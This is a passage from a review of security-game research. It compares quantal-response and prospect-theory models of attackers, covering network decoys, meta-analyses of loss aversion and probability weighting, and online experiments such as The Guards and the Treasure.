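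The bias has a mild effect on this criminal too. A corner with twice the true reward looks 1.84 times as good to him, which lowers the chance that he chooses it over the other corner from 67% to 65%. Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues did not compare their plan with one made for an unbiased criminal, or with an even spread of patrols. Their simulation shows that a computer can find such a plan in about four minutes, but not that modelling the bias improves the plan.

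### Coordinated decoys and a noisy attacker

*Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) models a military network in which ground robots depend on computer systems. An intruder who finds a fake server with no matching hardware may recognise it as fake, so the defender pairs each decoy in the cyber or physical layer with a replica in the other. The network has five cyber nodes and three physical ones, each with a known software flaw, and the attacker is assumed to be perfectly rational. *Beyond Best Response* keeps the same payoffs but uses a quantal attacker, and adds a 16-node network in which several machines have duplicates.

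The defender chooses the probability of placing a deception at each node, and the attacker, who knows these probabilities, picks one node. The values of the nodes come from public severity scores for the flaws. The attacker's value V runs from 1 to 10 and the defender's value W from −10 to −1. With the standard settings the payoffs are

- decoy at the attacked node: the defender gets 5 × V and the attacker gets −5 × V
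- decoy elsewhere: the defender gets 10 × W and the attacker gets 10 × V

The model also subtracts each side's costs from its own payoff and adds them to the other side's. If the decoy is on the main server with the Log4Shell flaw, a well-known vulnerability in a widely used logging program, and the attacker goes there, the defender gets 5 × 10 − 15 + 3 = 38. If the attacker instead hits a gateway that the defender values at −9, and the attack again costs 3, the defender gets −90 − 15 + 3 = −102. The defender loses far more by missing an attacker than it gains by capturing one, so it does better to spread the decoys. Putting them all on the most valuable node was the worst plan in every game, worse even than choosing nodes at random, because the attacker avoids that node.

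The probability p that a node holds the decoy works just like coverage. Excluding costs, the attacker's average payoff at that node is V × (10 − 15 × p). A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is the defender's best plan against a quantal attacker with a given λ. It exists for every λ and needs no tie-breaking rule, because the attacker's choice probabilities change smoothly with the plan.

As λ grows without limit, the defender's average from this plan approaches the classical value, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour. The chance that the attacker picks a target worth η less than the best one is at most e^(−λη), which goes to zero as λ grows. In the limit, the attacker chooses only among the best targets, and no mixture of them can give the defender more than the most favourable one does. The limit therefore cannot exceed the classical value.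 It equals that value whenever the defender can get arbitrarily close to it with a plan that leaves the attacker a single best target, which is possible for almost any set of payoffs.

The defender's payoff doesn't approach the classical value steadily as λ rises. On the eight-node network, scored with version 3 of the severity system, the classical value is −48.94. The best plan against a quantal attacker gives the defender −47.34 when λ is 0.1, −51.19 when λ is 0.5 and −49.88 when λ is 2. When λ is 500, the payoff is within 0.02 of the classical value. A nearly random attacker wastes many attacks on unimportant nodes. A nearly perfect attacker is dangerous but predictable, so the defender can steer the attack with small changes to the plan. An attacker in between does the most damage, usually finding the valuable nodes but not responding reliably to steering.

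The same λ means much more consistent choices here than in the gate experiments, because the attacker's largest prize is about 100 points instead of 10. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, put the estimates from human experiments at 4 to 16 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, which is roughly 0.04 to 0.16 for prizes of 100 points. By this rough conversion, the most damaging attacker, with a λ of 0.5, chooses far more consistently than the volunteers did. Volunteers would fall near the left end of the curve, where the defender does better than the classical value.

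### What happens at a tie

The largest difference between the classical plan and the quantal one comes from ties between targets. A planner who expects a perfect attacker shifts protection until several targets are equally attractive, because any protection beyond that point is wasted. On the 16-node network with version 3 scores, the classical plan leaves five nodes tied, three with the Log4Shell flaw and two gateways. The attacker gains the same from any of the five, but the defender loses more at some than at others. The classical value of the plan, −76.92, is the defender's best outcome among the five.

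A quantal attacker splits the attacks evenly among tied targets, whatever the value of λ, because equal averages give equal probabilities. As λ grows, the defender's result approaches the plain average over the tied targets, so the classical figure is too high by

overstatement = best outcome among the tied targets − average outcome among them

In this game that is about half a point, and the defender actually scores about −77.4 with the classical plan. With version 2 scores, nine nodes tie, and the defender's outcomes range from −63.1 to −91.7. The classical figure is −63.1, but the defender scores about −80 with the plan.

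The theory breaks the tie in the eight-door game with a tiny shift of protection, but that isn't enough against a noisy attacker. When λ is 2, the defender needs a gap of 1.15 points to make one target ten times as likely as another. Opening that gap in favour of one Log4Shell server means putting decoys there less often, and the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains there. The defender would lose nearly a point to recover half a point.

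The calculation changes when the attacker is more consistent or the stakes are higher. When λ is 50, a gap of 0.05 points gives the same ten-to-one odds and barely lowers the defender's score. With version 2 scores, the quantal plan for a λ of 2 scores −65.5 against an attacker with that λ, about 14 points more than the classical plan. But the tests left the classical plan's ties exactly in place, and a defender who followed the theory and slightly broke the tie would have closed some of the gap.

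### How much the quantal plan gains

*Beyond Best Response* tests what happens when the defender has the wrong λ. It tries every combination of assumed and true values from 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50 in four games (two networks, each with two versions of the scores). The quantal plan beat the classical plan in all 144 cases. On the 16-node network with version 3 scores, the gains were 0.03 to 0.49 points on a total of about −77, or at most 0.6%. The two plans put their decoys on the same nodes in nearly the same proportions.

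The much larger figures of 46% to 175% come from another test, in which the researchers made 25 versions of the 16-node game by varying the capture reward, the escape penalty, the costs and other settings. The quantal plan did best in all 25, and its lead grew with the reward for a capture. But the percentages are hard to interpret, because each version has its own payoff scale and a percentage depends on where zero lies. A gain of half a point is 0.6% of a loss of 77 and 50% of a loss of 1. The result's consistent direction is better evidence than its size, and the researchers also stress the consistency.

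They also tested the quantal plan for a λ of 2 against 18 attackers, most of whom did not follow the quantal formula for that λ. Some had noise of a different shape, some accepted any target within half a point of the best, and some chose perfectly most of the time and at random otherwise. The quantal plan won 12 of these comparisons, lost 4 by 0.12 to 0.24 points and practically tied 2. Its losses came against attackers who usually or always put everything on a single best target. Its largest win, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who broke near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most.

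### Learning the attacker's rule from play

The planner in these simulations is given a formula for how the attacker chooses targets. A defender without one could try to infer it from past attacks, and noise in the attacker's choices helps. In the two-target example, a perfect attacker always chooses A, so the defender learns only that A is better. If 68% of attacks hit A and 32% hit B, and the defender knows that λ is 0.76, the defender can calculate that A is better by ln(0.68/0.32)/0.76, or about one point.

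Wu, Fang and colleagues turn this into a general method. A defender who could observe exact attack frequencies would need to try only as many different plans as it has basic actions, however many targets there are. Real defenders see individual attacks, and they need to see more of them when the least popular target is attacked less often. The method also requires knowing λ in advance. The researchers could not get human data from security settings, so they used synthetic games, some with ten million simulated attacks. Learning became harder as the attacker approached perfect rationality.

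*Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (Shi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to computers. The defender can fake their visible features, such as the operating system, at a cost. The attacker gives each feature a weight and is more likely to attack machines with high totals, much as in SUQR. If there are n features, the defender can learn the weights by observing enough attacks on each of n different arrangements of them.

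Their method is guaranteed to tolerate only a few attacks that the intruder stages to mislead the defender. With six features, an error setting of 10% and a least-attacked machine that draws 5% of attacks, the guarantee covers about one staged attack in 4,800. A patient attacker has a reason to stage many more. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) analyses attackers who imitate a different type of attacker so that the defender learns the wrong payoffs.

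Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff directly from the coverage of each target, without a formula for the attacker's behavior. A search program then used the network to compare thousands of candidate plans. In each of the 90 games, a defender chooses which computers' traffic to inspect. For each game the network learned from 5,000 past plays against a simulated attacker. One kind of attacker followed prospect theory with the usual parameters, another followed quantal response, and a third believed that coverage was more even than it was.

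With four targets, the learned plans were hardly better than the plan for a perfect attacker. With 128 targets and one round of inspection, the defender lost 0.462 on average against the prospect-theory attacker when using the perfect-attacker plan, and 0.347 when using the learned plan. A defender who knew the attacker's exact rule lost 0.345, so learning from examples did almost as well as knowing the rule. But the training data were favorable to the defender, who collected the examples by trying thousands of random plans and saw the exact payoff of each against an attacker who never changed. The quantal attacker was also implausibly noisy. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and a λ of 0.8, it was at most five times as likely to choose the best possible target as the worst.

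The network did not predict especially well in these large games. Its average error against the prospect-theory attacker was 0.232, twice the gain from using it. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) explains why a poor forecast can still lead to a good plan. Suppose an attacker values three targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the defender has one guard. The best plan splits the guard between the first two. A defender who thinks the values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 makes a large error about the third target but arrives at the same plan. Perrault and colleagues therefore trained a model to maximise the defender's payoff instead of its predictive accuracy. On data from human players, a model trained for accuracy had a 2% to 20% lower prediction error but produced a worse defence.

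### Modelling a bias or hedging against errors

The gains in *Beyond Best Response* come mostly from hedging. The quantal plan no longer relies on a favourable tie-break, and almost any reason to expect unpredictable choices from the attacker would lead to the same change. The researchers also tried two plans that do not assume a single λ. One maximises the defender's average result over the six values of λ, and the other maximises the worst result. The table gives the defender's average on the 16-node network with version 3 scores.

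| Plan | True λ of 0.5 | True λ of 2 | True λ of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | −77.41 | −77.45 | −77.45 |
| Quantal, assumed λ of 2 | −77.36 | −77.28 | −77.16 |
| Best average over six values | −77.37 | −77.30 | −77.06 |
| Best worst case over six values | −77.37 | −77.30 | −77.06 |

The plans that hedge over λ score within a tenth of a point of the quantal plan, so an accurate estimate of the attacker's noise helps very little here. The study doesn't show how much an accurate estimate of a risk attitude would help, because none of its attackers weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities.

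Żychowski and Mańdziuk's results are the better evidence for modelling a bias. In their largest one-round games, a planner who knew the attacker's prospect-theory decision rule lost a quarter less than one who planned for a perfect attacker. That was their only comparison, and a robust plan might have achieved much of the same gain. They expect a plan built on the wrong bias to do badly, but they did not test one.

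Thakoor, Jabbari and colleagues, in *Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-Based Cyber Camouflage Games*, develop both approaches for defenders who disguise the machines on a network. For risk-averse attackers, they offer a plan based on prospect theory and a robust version that limits the defender's regret, its shortfall from the best plan in hindsight. For strictly competitive games, in which whatever is better for one side is worse for the other, they use a method that needs neither a model of the attacker nor past data. This fits Qian and colleagues' result for zero-sum games.

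## Evidence from gambles and ordinary strategic games

The prospect-theory attackers in those simulations misjudge risks because they are programmed to. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested whether people misjudge risks in the same way, mostly by asking volunteers to choose between gambles. Security researchers borrowed general patterns from that work, such as the dislike of losses, along with its numerical estimates, which have held up less well.

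### The original experiments, repeated

Kahneman and Tversky based the 1979 version of prospect theory on 20 questions, each a choice between two options with stated odds and payoffs. Their participants were students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States, and 64 to 141 people answered each question. Ruggeri et al. (2020) put 17 of those questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the sums of money.

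In the pooled data from all countries, 16 of the 17 questions gave the same result as in 1979, and on the other, people now split almost evenly. Within single countries, 247 of 304 results matched the original, and 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The share of matches ranged from 69% to 94% across countries but from 15% to 100% across questions, so the results depended more on the question than on the country.

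A match means only that a clear majority had the same preference as before. If 60% of people take the safer option, the pattern holds, but a defender who expects every attacker to take it will be wrong 40% of the time. No demographic characteristic consistently predicted people's answers, so the team could not say much about who would take the riskier option.

The 1992 study that supplied the usual parameters used hypothetical gambles, but many researchers still treat its median loss aversion of 2.25 as typical.

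### How strongly people dislike losses

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% chance that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. This is a little below the estimate of 2.25 and is based on far more people. The earlier working paper (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) gave a median of 1.69, lower than the mean because some studies reported very high values. About 94% of the estimates were above 1, the point at which people weigh gains and losses equally.

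Lukasz Walasek and colleagues used a stricter method and found a much lower average of 1.31. They included only published experiments whose gambles mixed gains with losses and whose raw data they could get, and they fitted the same model to all of them. This gave 19 estimates from 17 articles.

Whether loss aversion is 1.3 or 2 matters to a defender. In the two-target example, prospect theory with its other parameters at their usual values predicts an attack on B, the target with the milder penalty, only if loss aversion is above about 1.25. At 2.25 the attacker values B much more than the other target, but at 1.31 the values are 1.81 and 1.77, so with any noise in the choice rule the attacker would choose the two targets almost equally often.

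Part of the disagreement is about method. Many studies show people a list of bets with the same possible gain and increasing possible losses, and record where they stop accepting. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, explain how this method can make people look loss-averse even if they choose at random. Suppose each bet offers an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. Someone who refuses all four gets a loss aversion score of 10, and someone who refuses three, two, one or none gets 4, 2, 1.33 or 0. The average of those five scores is 3.47, so people who stop at random points on the list look extremely loss-averse on average.

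Zeif and Yechiam repeated an earlier list experiment with 400 online participants. Only 23% of them accepted an even bet to win or lose the same small amount, and loss aversion averaged 1.46. They then gave 401 new participants possible losses of $4 to $8 against a gain of $6, in random order. Of these, 51% accepted the even bet, and loss aversion averaged 0.92. Across five studies of this kind, with 2,001 people, they found no loss aversion for small amounts, but loss aversion of 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for amounts such as $100.

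Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, object that a person who accepts an even bet may still be loss-averse. Someone who gives an even chance a weight of 0.5 when it leads to a gain but 0.4 when it leads to a loss will be indifferent to the bet if their loss aversion is 1.25. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon therefore measured the value of gains and losses separately from the weights. They tested 266 students in Rotterdam, some with stakes 200 times as large as the others. Loss aversion stayed between 1.25 and 1.45 and was only slightly lower when the stakes were small.

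Both sides put loss aversion well below 2.25 but still disagree about the effect of stakes, which matters directly for security experiments. In the eight-door game, a player who met a guard behind the best-defended door lost 4 points, or 60 cents. If Zeif and Yechiam are right, such a game cannot show how loss-averse a person is when prison is at stake, whereas if Bleichrodt and L'Haridon are right, it can, but experimenters should expect a value of about 1.3. Neither paper settles the question for large real losses. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon used hypothetical money because few people will join an experiment in which they could lose a lot.

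Loss aversion also depends on who takes part. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, surveyed 3,000 people in representative samples of the US population, using real payments. They offered 1,000 of these people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a gamble that loses a dollar on average. Sixty per cent took it, against 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. A panel of 87 experts had predicted 31% for the students and 30% for the public.

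A longer series of questions, adapted to each person's earlier answers, confirmed the difference. In the representative samples, 47% to 57% of people were loss-tolerant, meaning that they gave gains more weight than losses, compared with 16% to 32% of students. Enjoyment of gambling alone does not explain this, because only 39% of the public preferred an even chance of $15 to a certain $5.90 when nothing could be lost. Chapman and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed loss tolerance because they mostly tested students, and because some offered no gambles that lose money on average. One well-known population survey used 56 gambles, none with a negative average.

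| Source | Participants | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 25 graduate students | median 2.25 |
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates from 150 articles | mean 1.96 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 19 estimates from 17 articles | mean 1.31 |
| Zeif and Yechiam | 2,001 online participants | none for small amounts, 1.54 at $100 |
| Bleichrodt and L'Haridon | 266 students | 1.25 to 1.45 |
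| Chapman and colleagues | 3,000 US residents | below 1 for about half |

With the other parameters at their usual values, a loss-tolerant attacker in the two-target example chooses A, the target with the severe penalty. A defender who relies on severe penalties to protect A is planning for the half of the population that resembles students in being averse to losses. Loss-tolerant people in these surveys were also more likely to have gambled recently and to have fewer financial assets. That might make them more common among thieves than among the public, but the surveys did not identify offenders, so this is a guess.

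Goossens (2025) retested myopic loss aversion, the finding that people take fewer risks when they judge each result separately than when they look at many results together. The retest had much more statistical power than almost all previous studies, and the effect appeared in every condition. A burglar who judges each job by itself may therefore be more cautious than one who thinks about a year's takings.

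### How people weigh stated probabilities

In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) pooled estimates of prospect theory's other parameters, as Brown and colleagues had done for loss aversion. Their 812 estimates came from 166 papers and covered about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The average exponents were 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so the tenth point adds less than it does with the usual 0.88. The weighting curve's γ, which measures sensitivity to probability, averaged 0.68.

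The inverse-S shape is the most dependable result. Imai and colleagues estimated about a 99% chance that a new study would find it. A few studies have reported the opposite S shape, which also appears in some security games, but their estimates were imprecise. After correction for this, none remained above 1, the threshold for an S shape.

The exact values are much less dependable. Differences between the studies, such as the method and the participants, explained about half of the variation in the exponents but only about a fifth in the weighting curve. The best single predictor was how the experimenter asked the question. For instance, people who worked through a list of choices seemed less sensitive to probability than people who made one choice at a time. Prospect theory treats these values as a person's preferences, which should not change with the format of the question.

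In the two-target example, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.71 with Imai and colleagues' average exponents and weighting curve and Brown and colleagues' average loss aversion. The forecast switches back to A even though loss aversion is still close to 2. The averages come from different sets of studies and the parameters are correlated, so this combination may not describe any actual person. Security researchers who tested "prospect theory" with the 1992 numbers were testing one of many versions of it, and another version would often have predicted a different target.

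Imai and colleagues also raise the possibility that probability weighting has little to do with risk. They cite work by Ryan Oprea in which people showed the same insensitivity when the task was equally complicated but involved no risk. In another experiment they cite, the insensitivity disappeared when people read a full description of the gambles and also saw samples of the results, although the samples added no new information. If the curve reflects trouble with a difficult calculation, an attacker who has time, a spreadsheet or a good feel for the odds should show less of it. The defender would then need to know how hard the attacker finds the problem, which is separate from the attacker's attitude to risk.

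### Odds that people read and odds that people learn

Almost all of that evidence comes from experiments that state the odds. A real attacker seldom gets a list of coverages and has to learn by watching or trying. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig collected the experiments that compare choices made from stated odds with choices made from experience. Typically, one group reads the odds of each option, while the other sees two boxes on a screen and can draw from each for free, as often as it likes, before making one choice that counts.

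Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that the two groups make nearly opposite choices. The table shows the share of people who took the gamble.

| Choice | Read the odds | Learned by drawing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a certain loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |

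The third row is the closest to an attacker's situation. Most people paid to avoid a 10% chance of a large loss when they read the odds, but most took the risk when they had learned the odds by drawing outcomes. People act as if a rare event is more likely than it is when they read its odds, and less likely than it is when they learn them by drawing.

Most of the difference comes from small samples. Suppose a guard protects a building on one night in ten, and several burglars each watch it for seven nights. About 48% of them (0.9^7) would see no guard and conclude that nobody guards the building. Another 37% would see a guard once and estimate the coverage at one in seven, which is too high. The average estimate would still be correct. A burglar who had instead read the figure of 10% would, on the usual weighting curve, treat it as 18%.

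People in the experiments did not search much longer than this burglar. They made a median of 20 draws from the two boxes combined, or 14 when one option was certain. In 36% of the trials, people stopped before they had seen every possible result. They tended to give extra weight to their latest draws, but only when they could choose when to stop. Some of the gap persisted even when experimenters made the samples match the true odds, so limited searching does not fully explain it.

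Wulff and colleagues analyzed 80 datasets in which about 4,400 people made 45,000 choices after learning about the options from experience, and compared these with 31,000 choices made from descriptions. On average, the two kinds of choices differed by 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain result. When both options were gambles, the gap nearly disappeared on the first measure and was much smaller on the second.

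An attacker choosing between two guarded buildings is choosing between two gambles, so the gap may have little effect on which one they attack. The gap is largest when the attacker decides whether to attack at all, because that is a choice between a gamble and staying home. Results from a security game that displays "10%" on a gate could therefore predict the choice of target fairly well but overstate how many people a light guard would deter. The gap grows as the event becomes rarer, so the overstatement would be greatest at the lightly guarded sites that a random patrol schedule always leaves.

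### Whether a person's risk attitude lasts

Predicting a particular attacker also assumes that their risk attitude is stable over time. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, using repeated measurements of 579,114 people. They compared 358 measures in three groups: questions about how willing people are to take risks, questions about how often they do risky things such as smoking, and tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

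Reliability, the share of the measured differences between people that is not random error, was about 0.6 for both kinds of question and 0.25 for the lottery tasks. Even if two lottery tasks measured the same attitude, their results would correlate at only about 0.25. Bagaïni and colleagues found low agreement between measures in general and question whether the measures capture one underlying trait.

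Measures of past behaviour in one area were sometimes far more stable, with a reliability of 0.91 for smoking but only 0.18 for ethical behaviour. Depending on the kind of behaviour, a record of what someone has done may therefore be more useful to a defender than their measured attitude to gambles. Some lottery measures do better than average. Chapman and colleagues found that their adaptive questions gave loss-aversion estimates that were more stable over six months than traditional measures of risk aversion and were related to gambling and investing outside the survey.

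The instability matters less to a defender planning for a whole population. Random errors cancel out over many people, so a group's average can stay steady even when each member's score changes from one measurement to the next. Security models that fit one set of parameters to all attackers need only this average, but models that estimate a single repeat offender's attitude from a handful of crimes need a stable measure of that person.

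### A network game with biased defenders

Unlike a gamble, a strategic game has an opponent who reacts. Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021) used such a game in *Network defense and behavioral biases* to test whether probability weighting distorts the defender's choices. Ninety-one students at Purdue University protected a critical computer in an attack graph, a diagram of the steps an intruder can take through a network. In each round they spread 24 units of defence over the links. A computer-controlled attacker then saw where they had placed the units and took the weakest path.

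In the simplest network, two paths lead to the target. Each has two links of its own, and both pass through a shared fifth link. If a link has x units, it stops the attacker with probability 1 − e^(−x/18.2). The attacker must get through every link on the path, and because the chances of getting through multiply, the exponents add up:

chance of stopping the attacker = 1 − e^(−units on the path / 18.2)

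A unit on the shared link counts towards both paths, so the best plan puts all 24 units there and stops 73% of attacks.

Woods and colleagues modelled probability weighting with a parameter α, which is 1 for a person who reads probabilities correctly and falls as the distortion grows. At an α of 0.5, a defender perceives the first unit on an empty link as stopping 18% of attacks, when it stops about 5%. Fully protecting the shared link stops 73%, but the defender perceives this as 57%. Such a defender moves some units to the other links, leaving 17.4 on the shared one, and stops 68% of attacks. Someone who ignored probabilities and gave every link the same number of units would stop 55%.

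To measure each student's α separately, the researchers first had the students play the attacker. One path might have two links, with success rates of 42% and 41%, and the other a 6% link followed by a certain one. The first path succeeds 17% of the time and the second 6%, but a person with an α below about 0.6 chooses the second because they overestimate the 6% and underestimate the 42% and 41%. Most of the students misjudged the probabilities only mildly. Three-fifths had an α of 0.8 or more, and only a fifth were below 0.64.

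The defence results partly supported probability weighting. Students with a lower α put fewer units on the shared link, as predicted, but the correlations were weak, at 0.26 in this network and 0.23 in a version where each unit stopped fewer attacks. About 40% of the students put less on the shared link than even a very strong distortion could explain. In another network, one path had five links and the other had two. Probability weighting predicts that people will protect the long path too little, because a little defence on each of its five links looks like a lot. More than half of the students made the opposite mistake and gave the long path more than the short one.

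Two simpler habits explained the students' choices better. Many tended to spread their units evenly over the links, even when some links were less useful than others. In a network with a useless link, 46% of students put more than one unit on it on average. Others preferred to stop the attacker early and put extra units near the entrance, although the game showed only the final result, so they didn't learn of an early stop any sooner. When Woods and colleagues accounted for both habits, α still helped to predict the allocation in two of the three networks with a shared link, though only marginally in one of them.

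The measure of α may also have captured more than probability weighting. It was strongly correlated (0.76) with how consistently the students chose, and students with a lower α were more likely to waste units on the useless link, a mistake that probability weighting cannot produce. General skill with this kind of puzzle would explain both. The researchers had also measured each student's α with ordinary lotteries, and the estimates from the lotteries and the attacker's task had a correlation of only 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance. Testing these students on gambles would therefore have told a defender very little about which path they would attack.

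## Online experiments with a single attack

Experiments with gambles produced several sets of parameters but little reason to trust any of them for a particular attacker. A more direct test is to publish a defender's plan and pay people to attack it. Most evidence of this kind comes from one online game, The Guards and the Treasure, which Tambe's group at the University of Southern California developed from the eight-door experiment with students.

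### The game and its players

The rules are the same as in the eight-door game. A player sees the coverage, reward and penalty of each of eight gates and opens one. The computer places three guards at random according to the displayed coverage.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, reported that plans built on new models of the attacker outperformed the leading alternative. Yang and colleagues' longer 2013 study added QRRU and a second set of prospect-theory parameters, fitted to game data.

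The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with good records on earlier tasks. Each got 50 cents for taking part and one cent for every point. They played 40 games in a shuffled order and didn't learn whether any attack had succeeded until the end, so success in one game could not influence the next. On average they took 28 minutes, or about 42 seconds a game, and earned a bonus of $1.45.

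The researchers chose payoffs that would make the models disagree, because an experiment can't distinguish between two models that lead to the same plan. They drew 1,000 random payoff structures (a payoff structure is the full set of rewards and penalties for the eight gates) and sorted them into four groups. They then discarded the structures for which the models led to similar plans, and from those that remained they took the one nearest the centre of each group. Three more structures came from the student experiments. Because of this selection, the differences in performance between the models are probably larger than a defender with ordinary payoffs would see.

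Each of the seven structures appeared with ten plans, making 70 games. Yang and colleagues report 80 to 91 players for each game, although the percentages they list for one structure fit a group of 60 players.

### Quantal response wins the first contest

COBRA had been the leading plan. In the eight-door game from the first section, Pita and colleagues found that one version of COBRA averaged −0.33 against students who saw the exact coverage, while the DOBSS plan averaged −2.19.

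Quantal response replaced it. In all seven payoff structures, the quantal plan with a λ of 0.55 earned the defender significantly more than the prospect-theory plan with the usual parameters. It also beat maximin in all seven, DOBSS in six and COBRA in five, and no rival beat it in any structure.

Yang and colleagues also checked how well each model predicted the players' choices. They counted how often players chose a gate other than the one a model ranked first. They also compared the predicted and actual shares of choices that each of the eight gates received, taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The table covers the 70 games not used to fit the models.

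| Model of the attacker | Choices that missed the model's first gate | Error in the predicted shares |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, always the best gate | 67% | 0.76 |
| Prospect theory, usual parameters | 71% | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory, fitted parameters | 71% | 0.81 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 67% | 0.23 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | 67% | 0.22 |
| QRRU | 65% | 0.21 |

Quantal response and expected utility mispredict the same 67% of choices because they always rank the same gate first. Prospect theory's error rate is four points higher here, with either set of parameters. Random guessing would miss 87.5%, so all these models predict better than chance.

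The large gap in the last column has a different cause. A model without noise predicts that every player will choose the same gate, which never happens. In one game the DOBSS plan made all eight gates equally attractive, so quantal response predicted 12.5% for each, the same as a uniform guess. Its error was still only 0.32, compared with 0.87 for the model that put everyone on the defender's preferred gate. Prospect theory's error of about 0.8 therefore comes mostly from its lack of a noise term.

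### Separating the score from the noise

The quantal model of the attacker scores gates by expected utility and allows for errors, while the basic prospect-theory model scores them by prospect theory and assumes no errors. The main comparison between the two doesn't show which of these differences mattered, so the result isn't clear evidence against prospect theory's account of risk.

Some of the other plans allow a fairer comparison. DOBSS and the basic prospect-theory plan both assume that the attacker attacks the best gate. COBRA and a more cautious prospect-theory plan both prepare for an attack on any gate within a margin of the best. Yang and colleagues list the coverage and the players' choices for every game, which is enough to calculate the defender's average points per attack over the seven payoff structures.

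| How the attacker chooses | Gates scored by expected utility | Gates scored by prospect theory, usual parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best gate | −1.23 | −1.32 |
| Any gate within a margin of the best | −0.64 | −0.61 |
| Better gates more often (quantal response, λ = 0.76) | −0.13 | no plan tested |

Switching from expected utility to prospect theory changed the defender's result by less than a tenth of a point. Allowing for errors halved the loss, whether the plan assumed expected utility or prospect theory. These averages use rounded coverage figures, and in most of the structures COBRA also assumes that players see the coverage as more even than it is. The quantal plan's better result is good evidence that a defender should expect errors, but almost no evidence about the players' risk attitudes, because no plan in the study assumed an attacker who scores gates by prospect theory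 and chooses noisily.

The same data do show that the players had risk attitudes. In four of the seven structures, the DOBSS plan gave the attacker equal average payoffs at all eight gates, so average payoffs cannot explain a consistent preference among them. In the game below, which 86 people played, every gate was worth 1.6 or 1.7 points on average.

| Gate | Coverage | Reward / penalty | Share of players |
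|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 10 / −7 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 8 / −4 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 3 / −6 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 7 / −8 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 6 / −4 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.59 | 7 / −2 | 23% |
| 7 | 0.37 | 8 / −9 | 5% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 2 / −3 | 36% |

More than half of the players chose either gate 8, which had almost no guard, or gate 6, which had the heaviest guard but the mildest penalty. With its usual parameters, prospect theory ranks these two gates first and second. Its top choice also drew more players than chance would predict in the other three level games. But 17% of the players chose gate 1, which offered the biggest prize and a heavy penalty, and which prospect theory ranks sixth of eight. The theory captures a real tendency in the group, but a defender who expects every attacker to make its top choice will be wrong about most of them.

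Players sometimes look cautious when choosing between options that carry no risk. In another of the level games, gates 6 and 8 had no guard, so each paid one point for certain. The screen still showed a penalty of 10 for gate 6 and 3 for gate 8. Of the 90 players, 24 chose gate 8 and 7 chose gate 6. Expected utility, quantal response and prospect theory all give the two gates identical scores. SUQR, which counts the penalty regardless of how likely it is, predicts that players will choose gate 8 nearly three times as often as gate 6. The players may have glanced at the penalty without considering whether it could apply, or they may not have believed that a gate with zero coverage was unguarded.

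Players also favoured lightly guarded gates when the average payoffs of the gates differed widely. Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment on four new structures, chosen because the QRRU plan differed most from the ordinary quantal plan on them. In one structure, the quantal plan left a gate with a coverage of 0.13, a reward of 1 and a penalty of −4. Attacking that gate was worth 0.35 points on average, over 3 points less than attacking the best gate. Quantal response with a λ of 0.76 predicts that about 4% of players would choose it, but 12% did. The QRRU plan guarded such gates more heavily. It did significantly better than the quantal plan in the two structures where the defender had a lot to lose at those gates, and made no difference in the two where the defender had only one point at stake.

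*Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, by Abbasi, Short and colleagues, added parts of prospect theory to noisy models, a comparison missing from the earlier table. It used a different game, in which 167 online players travelled between six metro stations collecting stars while two officers patrolled. A player who met an officer got no stars but lost nothing, so the game offered little scope for loss aversion. Passing the coverage through a weighting curve reduced SUQR's average error in predicting moves from 0.170 to 0.164, compared with 0.187 for quantal response and 0.196 for a model of a perfectly rational player. Applying a curved value function to the stars did not help. The best of the nine models also used gains and losses relative to the current station, but its errors were not significantly smaller than those of SUQR without prospect theory.

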